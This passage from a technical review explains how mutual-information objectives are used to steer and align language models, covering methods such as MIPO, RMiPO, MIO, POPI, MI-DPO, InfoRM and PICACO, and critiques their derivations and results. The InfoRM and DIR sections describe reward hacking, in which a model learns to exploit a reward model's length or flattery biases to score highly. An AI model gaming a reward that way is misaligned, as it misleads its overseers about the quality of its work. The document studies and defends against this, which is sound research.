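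Ratios of such tiny probabilities are mostly noise, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives many chances for one of them to be large. As α increases, the score depends less on whether a token is likely and more on the ratio, which contains no information about grammar. A bad token also affects all later choices, because the model conditions on it. Li, Galley and colleagues found in 2016 that subtracting a reply's own log-probability penalised fluent replies along with dull ones, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words.

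*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* describes a more common remedy, a plausibility threshold, which excludes any token that is too unlikely under the ordinary prompt, however high its ratio. This would remove the stray token in the example but probably not "honesty", which is plausible enough at 2 percent. A threshold therefore protects fluency better than it prevents echoing.

### Training on pairs from right and wrong prompts

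Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation for every response because the model runs twice. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, apply the contrast during training instead. Their method, mutual information preference optimisation (MIPO), needs no human labels. For each prompt, the model writes one response to that prompt and another to a different prompt drawn at random. DPO then treats the first as preferred and the second as rejected.

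Why should this have anything to do with PMI? Let π_ref(y|x) be the base model's probability for a response to prompt x, and π_ref(y) its average over all prompts. The preferred response comes from the first distribution and the rejected one from the second. Now take two responses, a and b, and ask which of them was the preferred one. The chance of drawing a as preferred and b as rejected is proportional to π_ref(a|x) π_ref(b), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to π_ref(b|x) π_ref(a). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

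P(a was preferred) = σ( PMI(x;a) − PMI(x;b) )

where σ is the logistic function and both PMIs are those of the base model. DPO predicts the same probability as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r(y) = β ln [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the reward implied by the trained model π. Its loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, so at the optimum r(y) must equal the PMI plus a constant. Solving for the trained model gives

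π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [ π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y) ]^(1/β)

This is the decoding formula with 1/β in place of α and whole responses in place of tokens. Training raises the average PMI of the model's responses, as measured under the base model, because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its PMI. A common setting, β = 0.1, corresponds to α = 10, far above the values that work in decoding. In practice, training on a limited number of pairs stops well short of this optimum.

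The reward stays fixed during training because it comes from the base model. Nam and colleagues consider this an advantage. If the reward depended on the current model's probabilities, the model could raise it by distorting those probabilities without writing more suitable responses. However, the result does not directly guarantee anything about the mutual information between prompts and the trained model's own responses.

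### Personalisation results

For personalisation, the prompt contains a query and a description of the user, which serves as the value statement. The preferred response answers the query using the right description, and the rejected response answers it using a random description or none.

Nam and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on three datasets. Two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, contain real people's choices between responses, from which GPT-4o inferred each user's preferences. The third, Multifaceted Bench, pairs instructions with synthetic preferences. A larger model from the same family judged the results against the response the person had chosen, or against GPT-4o's personalised response on Multifaceted Bench.

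The table shows win rates averaged over the three datasets. "Prompting" means giving the untrained model the user description. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and here its reward is the PMI computed under the model being trained. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, here with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge.

| Model | Prompting | PPO on PMI | RLAIF | SAMI | MIPO |
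|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.6% | 78.6% | 73.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 68.6% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

The paper's main figures are relative gains over prompting of 3 to 16 percent for four of the models and 51 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose win rate rose by 24 points from a low start. PPO on PMI helped little or made results worse, which fits the argument for a fixed reward. SAMI came within about a point of MIPO on every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the information contrast seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and SAMI's loss.

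MIPO lost its lead to RLAIF on the largest of the five models, where RLAIF with an added PMI reward did better still, at 76.3 percent. RLAIF failed on small models because the judges were poor. When Qwen2.5-3B judged responses from Community Alignment, it mostly gave full marks to both the response the person had chosen and the one they had rejected. In a separate experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, MIPO won 54 to 62 percent of direct comparisons with prompting, depending on the judge. Its gain over prompting therefore holds at a larger scale, but that experiment did not include RLAIF.

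The reported figures also favour MIPO somewhat, because they come from whichever way of choosing the rejected response worked best for each model and dataset. Using random descriptions throughout would reduce the 51 percent gain to 30 percent. Most of the difference comes from using rejected responses written without any description, which rewards the model for departing from its default behaviour as well as for fitting the particular user. The evaluation judges are another weak point, since they agreed with people's recorded choices at least 92 percent of the time if ties counted as agreement, but only 63 to 78 percent if they didn't.

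Two controls help show what models learn from this training. One used preferred responses to other queries as the rejected responses, so each pair differed in topic as well as in user. Qwen2.5-1.5B then scored 41 percent on Multifaceted Bench, barely above prompting and far below the 75 percent it reached with rejected responses to the same query. Presumably the model could tell the responses apart by topic, so it learned little about the user. The other control used random strings of characters as the rejected responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than with prompting, but Llama-3.2-3B rose from 83 to 90.5 percent, the same as after plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Llama-3.2-3B reached 94.8 percent with one random-description response per pair, so more than half of its gain did not depend on contrasting users.

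Responses also became more varied on average in all five models, as one would expect if they depended more on the user, though the change was negligible for Qwen2.5-7B. One example in the paper shows a less welcome form of dependence. A user who likes answers to be thoughtful about dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health-related matters asks why someone in a dialogue wants to join a colleague for a salad. The trained model responds with a list under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes", "Health-Related Matters" and "Social Interaction". The first three repeat the user's description almost word for word, as the token arithmetic would predict. The fourth is a good answer that the untrained model did not give.

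### Gains in mathematics without checking answers

The same training works on prompts that contain no user description. Nam and colleagues tested it on two sets of school mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, with each rejected response answering a different question:

| Model | Average accuracy before | After MIPO | After reinforcement learning with correct answers |
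|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.6% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 87.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

The paper again reports these gains in relative terms, as 1 to 20 percent. The smallest model gained the 20 percent, and the others gained between 0.5 and 2.6 points. Every model except the smallest lost a little on at least one of the four tests. MIPO beat reinforcement learning with access to the correct answers on four of the five models, but the reinforcement learning left the two larger Qwen models worse than before, and cut Qwen2.5-3B's score on one set of maths problems from 84.5 to 69.8 percent. MIPO's lead on those two models is therefore due more to a weak baseline, perhaps a badly tuned one, than to MIPO's own gains.

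The rise in accuracy is still surprising, because nothing in the training indicates which answers are right. A wrong solution that uses the numbers in the question has a high PMI with that question, just as a right one does. One explanation is that small models sometimes give responses that don't address the question, and the contrast trains them to address it. Another is that the optimum raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes likely responses even more likely, much as lowering the temperature does. This alone would improve accuracy if a model's most likely answer is right more often than a random sample of its answers. Nam and colleagues found that the trained models were more confident in their correct answers, which is consistent with the second explanation.

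Under either explanation, PMI does not measure whether a response is good. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the mutual information between queries and responses in preference data and found that, for some queries, it was higher for the dispreferred response. This could easily happen with harmful requests. "I can't help with that" suits thousands of queries and so has a low PMI with any one of them, while detailed instructions for picking a lock suit only a few and so have a higher PMI with those.

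### Letting PMI set the strength of a preference

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* proposes RMiPO, a more cautious use of PMI. RMiPO keeps the preference labels and uses PMI to set how strongly to train on each one. Here PMI relates the response to the user's prompt, not to a value statement.

RMiPO builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and asks the preferred response to lead the rejected one by a margin γ:

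loss = −log σ(Δ − γ)

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. A larger margin means that training keeps pushing on a pair for longer. SimPO uses one margin for the whole dataset, and finding a good one takes repeated training runs. RMiPO calculates a margin for each pair from D, the PMI of the preferred response minus the PMI of the rejected one:

γ = 0.3 + 1.3 × exp(−max(0, D))

The margin is 1.6 when D is zero or negative, meaning the preferred response is no more closely tied to the prompt than the rejected one. It falls to 0.78 when D is 1 nat and to 0.36 when D is 3 nats. A pair with Δ = 1 gets a training weight of 0.65 at the largest margin and 0.33 at the smallest, so training concentrates on pairs where PMI doesn't already favour the preferred response.

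A margin based on plain log-probabilities would be less useful, because a response can be probable simply by being generic, like the paper's example, "That's a great question". Li, Galley and colleagues tackled much the same problem in 2016. Subtracting the response's log-probability without the prompt removes the advantage of generic responses.

The experiments trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models on responses that GPT-4 had rated, then compared them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions on which a judge compares each answer with a reference model's. The figures are win rates corrected for length:

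| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| SimPER | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 38.1% | 49.1% |

RMiPO is well ahead of DPO and SimPO but only slightly ahead of SimPER, which has no margin to tune and doesn't use PMI. Without the length correction, SimPER scores higher on Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 39.5 percent to RMiPO's 37.0. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the Llama model trained with RMiPO favoured the preferred response in 64.8 percent of pairs, compared with 61.8 percent for DPO. This test measures how the model ranks existing responses and doesn't show how it would answer harmful requests.

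RMiPO took 6.75 hours to train, compared with 6.2 for SimPO and almost 8 for DPO. It used less memory than DPO because it needs no reference model, and it saves effort over SimPO because it doesn't require a search for a margin. RMiPO still requires choosing limits, set here at 0.3 and 1.6. Changing them moved Llama's win rate between 47.5 and 50.4 percent, a wider range than RMiPO's lead over SimPER. In an ablation on the same model, removing the PMI signal but keeping an adaptive margin lowered the score on a test of instruction following from 69.1 to 67.6. PMI seems to make a modest contribution here, and the labels still determine which response the model learns to prefer.

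## Information about human preferences in reward models and preference optimisation

The objectives described so far reward a response for depending on a stated value, but they give the same score whether the response follows that value or goes against it. Other methods replace the value statement with human preferences. The second variable is then either a label, C, that records which of two responses a person preferred, or a set of choices made by one user. This ties the dependence to human judgements, but it requires people to supply them.

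The mutual information between a reward model's scores and the preference labels does not show whether the model favours the preferred response or the rejected one. Suppose one reward model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.8 in every pair, and another gives it 0.2. Either model's scores identify the label perfectly, so both carry the full 1 bit. The bound used in training does distinguish the two models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual reward-model loss is a Barber–Agakov bound on the information between the label and the pair, with the reward model as the classifier. The bound is 0.47 nats for the first model and −0.92 for the second, so training favours the first. Since the pairs and labels are fixed, training tightens the bound without changing the information between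 them.

### MIO and the falling probability of chosen responses

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, applies a similar reading to the language model itself. It imagines one ideal model that writes the chosen responses and another that writes the rejected ones. The language model should share as much information as possible with the first and as little as possible with the second. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan bound to one chosen and one rejected response gives the objective

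log σ(T_chosen − T_rejected)

This is the standard objective for a reward model if T is a separate network, and the DPO objective if T is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

The derivation works better as an analogy than as a proof. When two models answer the same prompt separately, their responses share no information once the prompt is known, so it is unclear what quantity the formula bounds.

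The paper uses the analogy to explain a known fault of DPO, which often makes chosen responses less likely during training, along with the rejected ones. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's by 8, the loss improves. The paper traces the fault to the gradients. When the chosen response is 100 times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability. The two responses usually share many tokens, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. The size of this imbalance depends on the units, though, and the loss is equally sensitive to the two responses' log-probabilities.

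The proposed replacement, MIO (mutual information optimisation, a different method from MIPO), uses a Jensen–Shannon estimator, which averages logistic terms instead of taking the logarithm of an average. Let u be the chosen response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let v be the same ratio for the rejected response. In its simplest form, the loss is

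L = ln(1 + 1/u) + ½ ln(1 + u) + ½ ln(1 + v)

Both ratios start at 1. The last term falls as the rejected response becomes less likely. The first two terms depend only on the chosen response, and their sum is lowest at u = 2, so training moves that response's probability towards twice its original value, whether from below or above. Making the rejected response less likely can lower the loss by at most 0.35, while the loss grows without limit as the chosen response's probability approaches zero. MIO therefore can't keep lowering its loss by making both responses less likely, as DPO can.

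In a toy problem with four prompts and ten possible responses, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses when the rejected response started out very unlikely, and MIO never did. In Mistral-7B, trained on 64,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4, MIO raised the chosen responses' probabilities relative to the reference model. An earlier method, NCA, also raised them, though by less, so the Jensen–Shannon estimator is not the only way to keep them from falling.

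Across eight reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, MIO beat DPO by an average of 1.4 to 2.9 points on three models. It ranked first among ten preference-training methods in 20 of 24 comparisons, but several of those leads were under 0.1 points. One benchmark also looks broken, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.04 percent on a set of competition problems before this training but 49 percent on the hardest part of the same set. The scoring program probably couldn't parse the model's answers on the full set. None of the eight benchmarks tests whether a model follows a value.

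The paper also attributes RLHF's failure to teach answers that the base model almost never gives to the Donsker–Varadhan bound. It proves that the training signal for such an answer vanishes as the answer's probability approaches zero. However, this happens with any objective averaged over the model's own samples, so a different estimator would not prevent it.

### Weighing several preferences

A single label per pair hides the fact that people want several things from a response. MI-EPO, the method in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* that replaces SAMI's constitution with numerical weights W (such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness), has an objective with two terms:

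I(Y;W|X) + Σₖ wₖ I(Y;Cₖ|X,W)

Here Cₖ is the feedback on objective k. The first term makes responses differ between weights, and the second determines how they differ, through a DPO loss for each objective multiplied by that objective's weight.

During training, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model for each objective picks the better one. Human judgement therefore enters only through whatever data was used to train the reward models. For the first term, MI-EPO lowers a response's probability under randomly drawn weights. It blocks the gradient that would raise the probability under the response's own weights, so that the model does not overfit to its own text.

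An earlier method, MO-ODPO, lacks the first term but is otherwise identical, so comparing the two shows what the steering information adds. The table gives MO-ODPO's result first and MI-EPO's second. Coverage is the hypervolume, which grows as a method reaches better and more varied trade-offs. Match is the average inner product of weights and rewards. Spread measures how much rewards vary under the same weights, so lower is better.

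| Model and objectives | Coverage | Match | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.54 → 2.70 | 0.82 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.68 → 1.98 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, with humour added | 3.12 → 5.84 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.44 |

The steering term improved the results on every measure, though only modestly in the second row. The test scores also came from reward models, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

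### Summaries that predict a user's choices

Numerical weights are a crude description of a person. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, use words instead. One language model reads a user's past choices and writes a short summary, z. A second model, the generator, sees the summary when it answers the user's prompts. Both models share one DPO loss, which Chen and colleagues show is equal to

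generator error + H(C|X) − I(C;z|X)

The generator error is the KL divergence between the user's true preference probabilities, given the summary, and those implied by the generator. H(C|X) is fixed, so a summary is credited for the information it provides about the user's choice beyond what is in the prompt. If users split evenly over a pair of responses, H(C|X) is 0.69 nats. A summary that makes the choice 90 percent predictable leaves 0.33 nats of uncertainty, so it is credited with 0.37 nats.

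A summary line that fits every user, such as "likes accurate answers", carries no information about C. It could still lower the loss by helping the generator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective allows summaries tailored to the generator used in training.

They train the summariser by reinforcement learning, sampling eight summaries for each user and rewarding those that give a lower loss. The generator can stay frozen or receive fine-tuning afterwards. The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B for both roles and gave the summariser four to eight of each user's choices. GPT-4o, which saw a description of the user, compared each response with one from the model without personalisation. The table shows how often the personalised response won:

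| What the generator sees | Science explanations | Media reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's choices, about 3,000 tokens | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Summary before training, about 535 tokens | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI summary, 53 to 321 tokens | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| POPI summary, with a fine-tuned generator | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

The gain came from the content of the summaries, not their brevity, since asking the untrained summariser for about 80 tokens left its win rate on explanations at 47.5 percent. The trained summaries also worked with eight models not used in training, with average win rates of 70.8 percent on explanations, 79.9 percent on reviews and 52.6 percent on roleplay. This suggests that the summaries mostly describe the user rather than just suit one generator. Some stronger models did not need them. On explanations, DeepSeek-R1 won 79.4 percent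 of comparisons when given the user's choices directly and 70.9 percent with the summary.

### Mutual information as a cost

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, derive an objective that penalises mutual information. Their method, MI-DPO, keeps RLHF's penalty for moving away from a reference model but replaces that model with a prior ζ(y), a distribution over responses that is the same for every prompt. The objective is

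average reward − (1/β) × average over prompts of D(π(y|x)‖ζ(y))

Tutunov and colleagues then optimise the prior, ζ, as well as the policy. The average divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt and response. The best prior is the true marginal, which is the response's probability averaged over all prompts, because the average divergence then equals the mutual information.

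Suppose half the users ask for the capital of Australia and half for the capital of Canada, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The best prior gives Canberra and Ottawa a probability of 0.5 each. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's prior probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales, so it answers correctly with probability e^β/(1 + e^β). This probability is 73 percent for β = 1 and 99.3 percent for β = 5. The policy's answer depends on the question only as far as the gain in reward justifies. Information theorists study the same trade-off as rate-distortion, the problem of communicating as accurately as possible at a limited transmission rate.

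Tutunov and colleagues also show that particular choices of the prior ζ reproduce DPO, SimPO and several other variants. But these priors depend on the prompt, and some also depend on the model being trained, so the penalty in those variants is no longer I(X;Y).

A designer can penalise I(X;Y) and still reward dependence on a value, because the two are separate parts of the total:

I(X,V;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(V;Y|X)

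In the dry cake example, the second part is 1 bit. The first is zero because each question gets a "yes" half the time, averaged over honesty and kindness, so the answer gives no information about which question the user asked.

The two aims conflict only if the prompt in MI-DPO includes the value statement, because the penalty then applies to all of I(X,V;Y). Even then, if the designer adds a reward of λ per nat for I(V;Y|X), the net reward is λ − 1/β per nat, which is positive whenever λ is greater than 1/β.

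### Compressing a reward model

Penalising information can also make a reward model harder to exploit. In reward hacking, a language model learns to write responses that score highly without being better, often because the reward model has picked up incidental features such as length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, address this with an information bottleneck, which compresses an input while keeping what helps to predict a target. Their reward model turns each response into a vector and computes the reward from that vector alone. Let R be a labelled pair of responses with their prompt, and S their compressed representation. The objective is

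I(S;C) − β I(R;S|C)

The network outputs a mean and a variance for each vector and then samples the vector, so the representation is noisy. The usual reward-model loss provides the bound for the first term. InfoRM bounds the second term by penalising the KL divergence between the vector's distribution and a fixed Gaussian. Encoding a detail clearly enough to survive the noise raises this penalty, so the network should keep only details that help predict people's choices.

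In a simulation, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training data in place of a human, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately reversed. When a language model was trained against a standard reward model, its reward kept rising while its score from the simulated human fell. Both scores kept rising when the language model was trained against InfoRM instead.

Miao and colleagues then trained on real preference data and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM won 54.5 percent of comparisons with a standard reward model and lost 12 percent, with the rest tied. When the standard model was used with a KL penalty, InfoRM won 49 percent and lost 19.5 percent. Its advantage was smaller over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. On instructions outside the training data, InfoRM won 30.3 percent of comparisons with WARM and lost 29.2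 percent.

A longer study by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that InfoRM's results on harmlessness prompts still declined late in training. The study added a penalty, called IBL, for responses whose compressed representation lies far from those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table shows wins and losses on harmlessness prompts against a standard reward model with a KL penalty:

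| Model | InfoRM, wins and losses | InfoRM with IBL, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9%, 28.4% | 42.8%, 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6%, 32.9% | 45.2%, 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7%, 37.8% | 33.9%, 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1%, 27.3% | 42.1%, 18.8% |

Without IBL, InfoRM lost more often than it won on two of the four models, so compression alone did not reliably beat the ordinary KL penalty.

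The study also uses distance in the compressed space to detect reward hacking. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as hacked, for example because they were repetitive or overcautious, lay unusually far from the original model's responses. The share of such outliers rose sharply when training against a standard reward model began to go wrong. A low share of outliers is weak evidence that IBL works, because IBL penalises that distance directly, so the GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence.

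### Features that predict preferences for the wrong reason

An information bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels, so it can keep length if people tend to choose longer answers. Li and colleagues raise this objection, and their method, DIR, requires the designer to name the unwanted feature, such as which response is longer. Training then minimises the usual reward-model loss plus a CLUB estimate of the mutual information between the model's internal states and that feature.

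InfoRM had mixed results in their tests. After reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B, it left the average score on nine benchmarks unchanged at 62.8 percent, while DIR raised it to 66.2 percent. About three quarters of DIR's gain came from one trivia test, on which the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9 percent. DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.47, so most of the length bias may have remained.

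InfoRM did better against flattery. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to 40 percent of the training pairs, attaching it to the preferred response in 70 percent of those cases. They tested each reward model on pairs where the worse response contained the phrase. The standard model picked the better response 82.6 percent of the time, InfoRM 87.2 percent and DIR 88.6 percent. Here, InfoRM's compression achieved most of DIR's improvement without anyone having to specify the bias.

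*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead divides the representation into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length or style, so the reward should stay the same when only the latter change. Preference labels alone can't establish this division, because when a person chooses a long, careful answer, we can't tell from the label whether they chose it for its length or its care.

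## Total correlation and the search for one instruction that serves several values

Most of the methods described so far change a model's weights or use its token probabilities. People who use a commercial model can often change only the prompt, and they usually want the model to follow several values at once. Jiang and colleagues show that GPT-4o disregards some values when a prompt names several, a problem they call the instruction bottleneck. Their method, PICACO, searches for an instruction that serves all the values without changing the model. Its objective comes from total correlation, which measures dependence among any number of variables.

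### Choosing a prompt by mutual information

The simplest way to improve a prompt is to write several and keep the best. Sorensen and colleagues do this without labels, by estimating the mutual information between a task's inputs and the model's answers under each prompt template. They run the model on 500 inputs and record the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. A template's score is the entropy of the average distribution, which estimates H(Y), minus the average entropy of the individual distributions, which estimates H(Y|X).

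Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. Under one template, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for half the reviews and 0.1 for the rest. The average distribution is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the distribution for each review has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the template scores 0.53 bits. Under another template, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for every review. The model is just as confident, but the template scores zero because the model's answers don't depend on the reviews.

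Outside the two tasks on which almost no template beat chance, the method picked a better-than-average template 83 percent of the time across eight models, and every time with the two largest.

The score favours evenly spread answers, so it suits tasks whose right answers are also evenly spread. If 90 percent of the reviews were positive, a perfect template would score 0.47 bits, less than the 0.53 bits of a template that led the model to call half of them negative.

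The larger problem for steering is that the score doesn't involve any values. Instructions to be honest and instructions to flatter could both make responses depend closely on the query. Choosing between them requires an objective that relates the response to the intended values.

Later methods write new text instead of choosing from a fixed list. *IROTE* (2025) optimises a self-reflective text in the prompt to bring out human-like traits. In one set of results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the fairness score from the unmodified model's 4.56 to 7.22, the highest of the nine conditions. EvoPrompt, another prompt optimiser, did better on loyalty, scoring 9.89 to IROTE's 8.28. The unmodified model already had the maximum score of 10.00 for care. PICACO is similar to IROTE but is designed to make one instruction work for a whole set of values.

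### What total correlation measures

Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960. It is the sum of several variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC(V) = Σₖ H(Vₖ) − H(V)

V stands for the set of values V₁ to V_K. Total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and for two variables it equals their mutual information.

Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, measure how much of this dependence another variable explains. They take the total correlation and subtract what remains once that other variable is known. If the other variable is a response Y, this gives

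TC(V;Y) = TC(V) − TC(V|Y) = Σₖ I(Vₖ;Y) − I(V;Y)

The last form comes from writing out the entropies and regrouping them. It adds up the information the response carries about each value separately, then subtracts the information it carries about the whole set.

Fever and coughing tend to occur together. If they were unrelated both among people with flu and among people without it, then flu would explain all the correlation between them. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) describes this case, in which the explaining variable is a common cause of all the others.

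Gao and colleagues use the measure to learn compact descriptions of data. They point out that a description can get the full score just by copying the data, since nothing is then left to explain. To prevent this, they also require the parts of the description to be as independent of one another as possible. In value steering, a response that recited its value statements would be such a copy.

### Two values, worked through

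Suppose a designer tosses one coin to decide whether the prompt asks for honesty and another to decide whether it asks for kindness. Each value then has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two are independent. The table shows what different kinds of response would score, along with a case where a single coin decides both values:

| How the designer chooses | What the response reveals | Information about honesty | Information about kindness | Information about the pair | Total correlation explained |
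|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | Both values | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two coins | Neither value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two coins | Honesty only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two coins | Only whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One coin | Both values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row would describe a model that added a disclaimer whenever the prompt asked for exactly one of the two values. The disclaimer alone gives no information about whether the prompt asked for honesty or whether it asked for kindness, but it makes the two requests dependent. Anyone who sees the disclaimer and learns that the prompt asked for honesty knows that it didn't ask for kindness.

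When the values are independent, the score can never be above zero, because there is no correlation to explain. The pure measure therefore gives a model that clearly expresses both values the same score as a model that ignores both.

Rewarding a response for the total correlation it explains also fails to encourage the model to express every value when the values are correlated. Suppose the honesty and kindness settings agree 90 percent of the time, which gives a total correlation of 0.53 bits. A response that reveals both settings explains all 0.53 bits, but so does a response that reveals only honesty. The second response carries 1 bit about honesty, 0.53 bits about kindness and 1 bit about the pair, so it explains 1 + 0.53 − 1 = 0.53 bits. Once honesty is known, no correlation is left to explain, so the model gets the same score if it ignores kindness.

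Jiang and colleagues write that the measure is highest only when the response encodes the correlation across all the values, and conclude that such a response is as compatible as possible with all of them. The cases above show that this doesn't follow. The sum of the separate terms, used alone, would be a better objective. For the first four rows it gives 2, 0, 1 and 0 bits, which is the order a designer would want.

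### How PICACO searches for an instruction

The search starts from a plain instruction, such as one telling the model to always reflect benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. It uses 50 queries and eight example conversations, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers edited by hand until they scored well. It then alternates between two steps for up to ten rounds.

The first step improves the responses. For each query, the target model writes new responses under the best instruction so far. GPT-4o-mini rates each response from 1 to 5 on every value, and these ratings give the conformity term. A redundancy penalty lowers the score of responses that resemble a reference text about the values. PICACO adds the new responses to a pool and keeps the best ten for each query.

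In the second step, a model, usually the target model itself, receives three of the example conversations and four earlier instructions labelled from "poor" to "good", and is asked to write a better instruction. It produces 15 new instructions per round. PICACO scores these and the 15 best earlier ones by how likely each makes the responses in the pool, and keeps the best one for the next round.

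PICACO estimates how likely a pooled response is without access to the model's probabilities. It generates ten new responses under the instruction and averages their embedding similarity to the pooled one. An instruction should therefore score well if the model's responses under it resemble the good ones already found.

When the search targeted the same four values for o4-mini, a reasoning model, it produced an instruction with several steps. Every reply must acknowledge the user's feelings, cite a law, ethical principle or community norm, include a proverb, custom or story, and name two risks with safeguards. This covers all four values, but the model would presumably add these elements even when answering a simple factual question.

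### What the search optimises

PICACO's stated objective is the total correlation explained by the response, given the query. Jiang and colleagues bound the separate terms from below with a Barber–Agakov bound and the joint term from above with a version of CLUB. Leaving out the average over queries, this gives

β Σₖ E[ln q(vₖ|x,y)] − E[ln q(s|x,y)] + E₀[ln q(s|x,y)]

The first two averages are over responses written with the instruction, and E₀ is over responses written without it. The judge model supplies q(vₖ|x,y). The reference text s is either the example conversations or explanations of the values. The constant β sets the weight of conformity relative to redundancy.

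PICACO keeps the values fixed during the search, and its derivation treats the chosen set as certain, so the true mutual information and total correlation are zero under every instruction. The Barber–Agakov lower bound still holds, because the average of ln q(vₖ|x,y) cannot be above zero. Raising this average makes the judge more confident that the response fits the value, but the mutual information stays at zero. PICACO therefore optimises a judge's log-score minus a similarity penalty.

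A version that measured real information would have to switch values on and off at random and check whether the settings could be inferred from the responses. The weights on the terms would then need to change. Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the sets of cultural values. At that setting, if four independent values varied and the terms were exact, a model whose responses revealed all four would score 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 bits, while a model whose responses didn't depend on them would score zero.

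The conformity term has a further problem. Jiang and colleagues specify that the judge's ratings become probabilities that sum to 1 across the intended values. This treats the values as alternatives, as if a response could express only one of them. The Barber–Agakov bound calls for a separate distribution for each value, over whether that value is present or absent. The table compares dividing each rating by the sum of the four ratings with simply dividing it by 5:

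| Ratings on four values | Sum of logs, ratings divided by their sum | Sum of logs, ratings divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | −5.55 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | −5.55 | −3.67 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | −5.56 | −0.22 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | −6.26 | −1.61 |

If the ratings have to sum to 1, the term measures how evenly the values are expressed, not how strongly. Weak but even expression scores the same as strong, even expression, and slightly better than three perfect ratings and a 4.

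The redundancy penalty isn't based on a probability either. It uses

q(s|x,y) = 1 + Sim(s,y) − Sim(x,y)

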